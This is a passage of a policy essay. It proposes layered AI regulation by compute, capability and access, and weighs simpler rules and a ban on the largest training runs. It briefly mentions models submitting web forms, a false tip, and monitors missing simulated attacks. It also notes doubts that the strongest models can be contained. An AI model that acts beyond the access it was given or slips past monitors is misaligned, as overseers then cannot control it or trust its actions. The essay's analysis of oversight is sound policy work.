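The United States and China have already agreed on at least one limit on access. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment can be understood without defining AGI, but verifying it would mean inspecting some of the world's most secret software.

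### A layered design

These strengths and weaknesses suggest using compute to choose which models to test, capability to set the developer's duties, and access to set the deployer's.

Before training a model with more than 10^25 operations, a developer would register the run, protect the model against theft, and prepare to keep its test results secure. The regulator could extend these requirements to smaller models that performed unusually well. Crossing the compute threshold would lead only to testing, so it would matter less that compute is a poor measure of danger.

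The developer's further duties would depend on the test results. A model with no dangerous skills could go on sale with a published summary. One that greatly helped attackers would need stronger security, filters and a gradual release, and the developer would need the regulator's agreement before offering the dangerous skills to the general public. CeSIA, a French non-profit that Bello quotes, objects to letting companies set the minimum levels because "a safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor". The law would set these levels, and companies could adopt stricter ones.

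A deployer's duties would start when it connected a model to something important. If it gave the model limited access, it would need only an inventory of the model's permissions. Above the access-based threshold, it would also need an audit, a tested way to stop the system, and a named person responsible for stopping it. Developers would count as deployers when they used their own models, including in tests on the open internet. The EU has a precedent, since the AI Act's exemption for testing before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

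Deployers would need to know how capable their model was, because the same permission is riskier with a more capable model. The regulator could publish each model's tested level, and test popular downloadable models itself if their developers didn't cooperate. The retailer could then look up Qwen's level. If it switched to a model with a higher level, it would have to recheck the limits it had placed on the model.

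Under this design, Anthropic would have had to block or monitor form submissions before letting Haiku 4.5 use random websites, even if the model needed no special safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to make secure arrangements for their cryptography results before the tests began, and the law would have required them to report what they found. OpenAI could still have released Astra gradually, but the regulator would have had a say in when more people got Astra's strongest hacking abilities. The retailer would have had to keep an inventory and, if enough refunds were at stake, undergo an audit.

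The design's main weakness is the handover between developer and deployer. A developer may test a model without the tools that a customer later adds, and the customer may assume the test covered them. Goemans and colleagues' examples show how much such additions can change a model's abilities. Deployers should therefore have to report surprising new abilities, and regulators should retest the model when several reports describe similar ones. This would cost money and require staff who understand both models and businesses, and governments have few of them.

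### The case for simpler rules

A company with 200 lawyers can work through three kinds of threshold, but a start-up may give up or move elsewhere. Complicated rules also give officials more discretion and companies more ways to evade them. A simpler law might require developers to report training runs above a published size, require everyone to report serious incidents, and make companies pay for the damage their systems cause. A small agency could enforce it, and an engineer could understand it without legal advice.

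Events in the United States in June support part of this argument. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the proposed vetting system left some people in the industry longing for regulation like President Biden's. Biden's order set a reporting threshold that developers could calculate in advance. Companies that had welcomed its repeal found that unpredictable government decisions could cause them more trouble than a published rule.

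The simple law would have handled two of the cases reasonably well. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to report the encryption weaknesses, and the retailer would have had to pay for any damage, which would have given it a reason to limit refunds. The law would have done less about the false tip, since Anthropic couldn't have reported an incident it hadn't noticed. Liability has the same weakness, and it also does little when the responsible company can't pay. Still, this law would be a good start. Legislators could then add access-based duties, beginning with banking and healthcare, where regulators already inspect companies' systems.

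### The case for an outright ban

Every layer of the combined design depends on people noticing danger in time. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, monitors have missed simulated attacks, and employees of the leading companies doubt that they can contain their strongest models. If a developer finds out only after training that a model is too dangerous, someone may steal it. A ban on very large training runs takes effect earlier, before the model exists.

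This argument is stronger when the risk is repeated. If each new generation of models had a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance over ten generations would be 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure. But a regulator that assesses each generation separately may never see a risk large enough to justify refusing approval, even if the combined risk is far more than the public would accept.

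A ban would also be easier to verify than a system of conditional approval, because inspectors would only have to check that nobody was doing a very large training run, without judging whether the resulting model was safe. This works only if the ban uses a compute limit, like Aguirre's, instead of the verbal definitions of superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill.

The encryption weaknesses support a ban in one respect, because nobody can undo a discovery. They also provide the best argument against one. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the flaws always existed and that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. If the United States had stopped alone, somebody else might have found the same flaws and kept quiet. The companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but it is sound against a unilateral ban. It is much weaker against a verified agreement that includes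 China, because such an agreement would slow the other laboratories too.

Until such an agreement exists, a temporary international limit on the largest training runs is a better aim than a permanent national ban. It would give researchers time to improve tests and containment methods, and states could extend it if the researchers failed. But it would not have prevented the false tip or a mistake by the retailer's assistant, because both involve existing models. Governments would still need access-based duties while the limit was in force.
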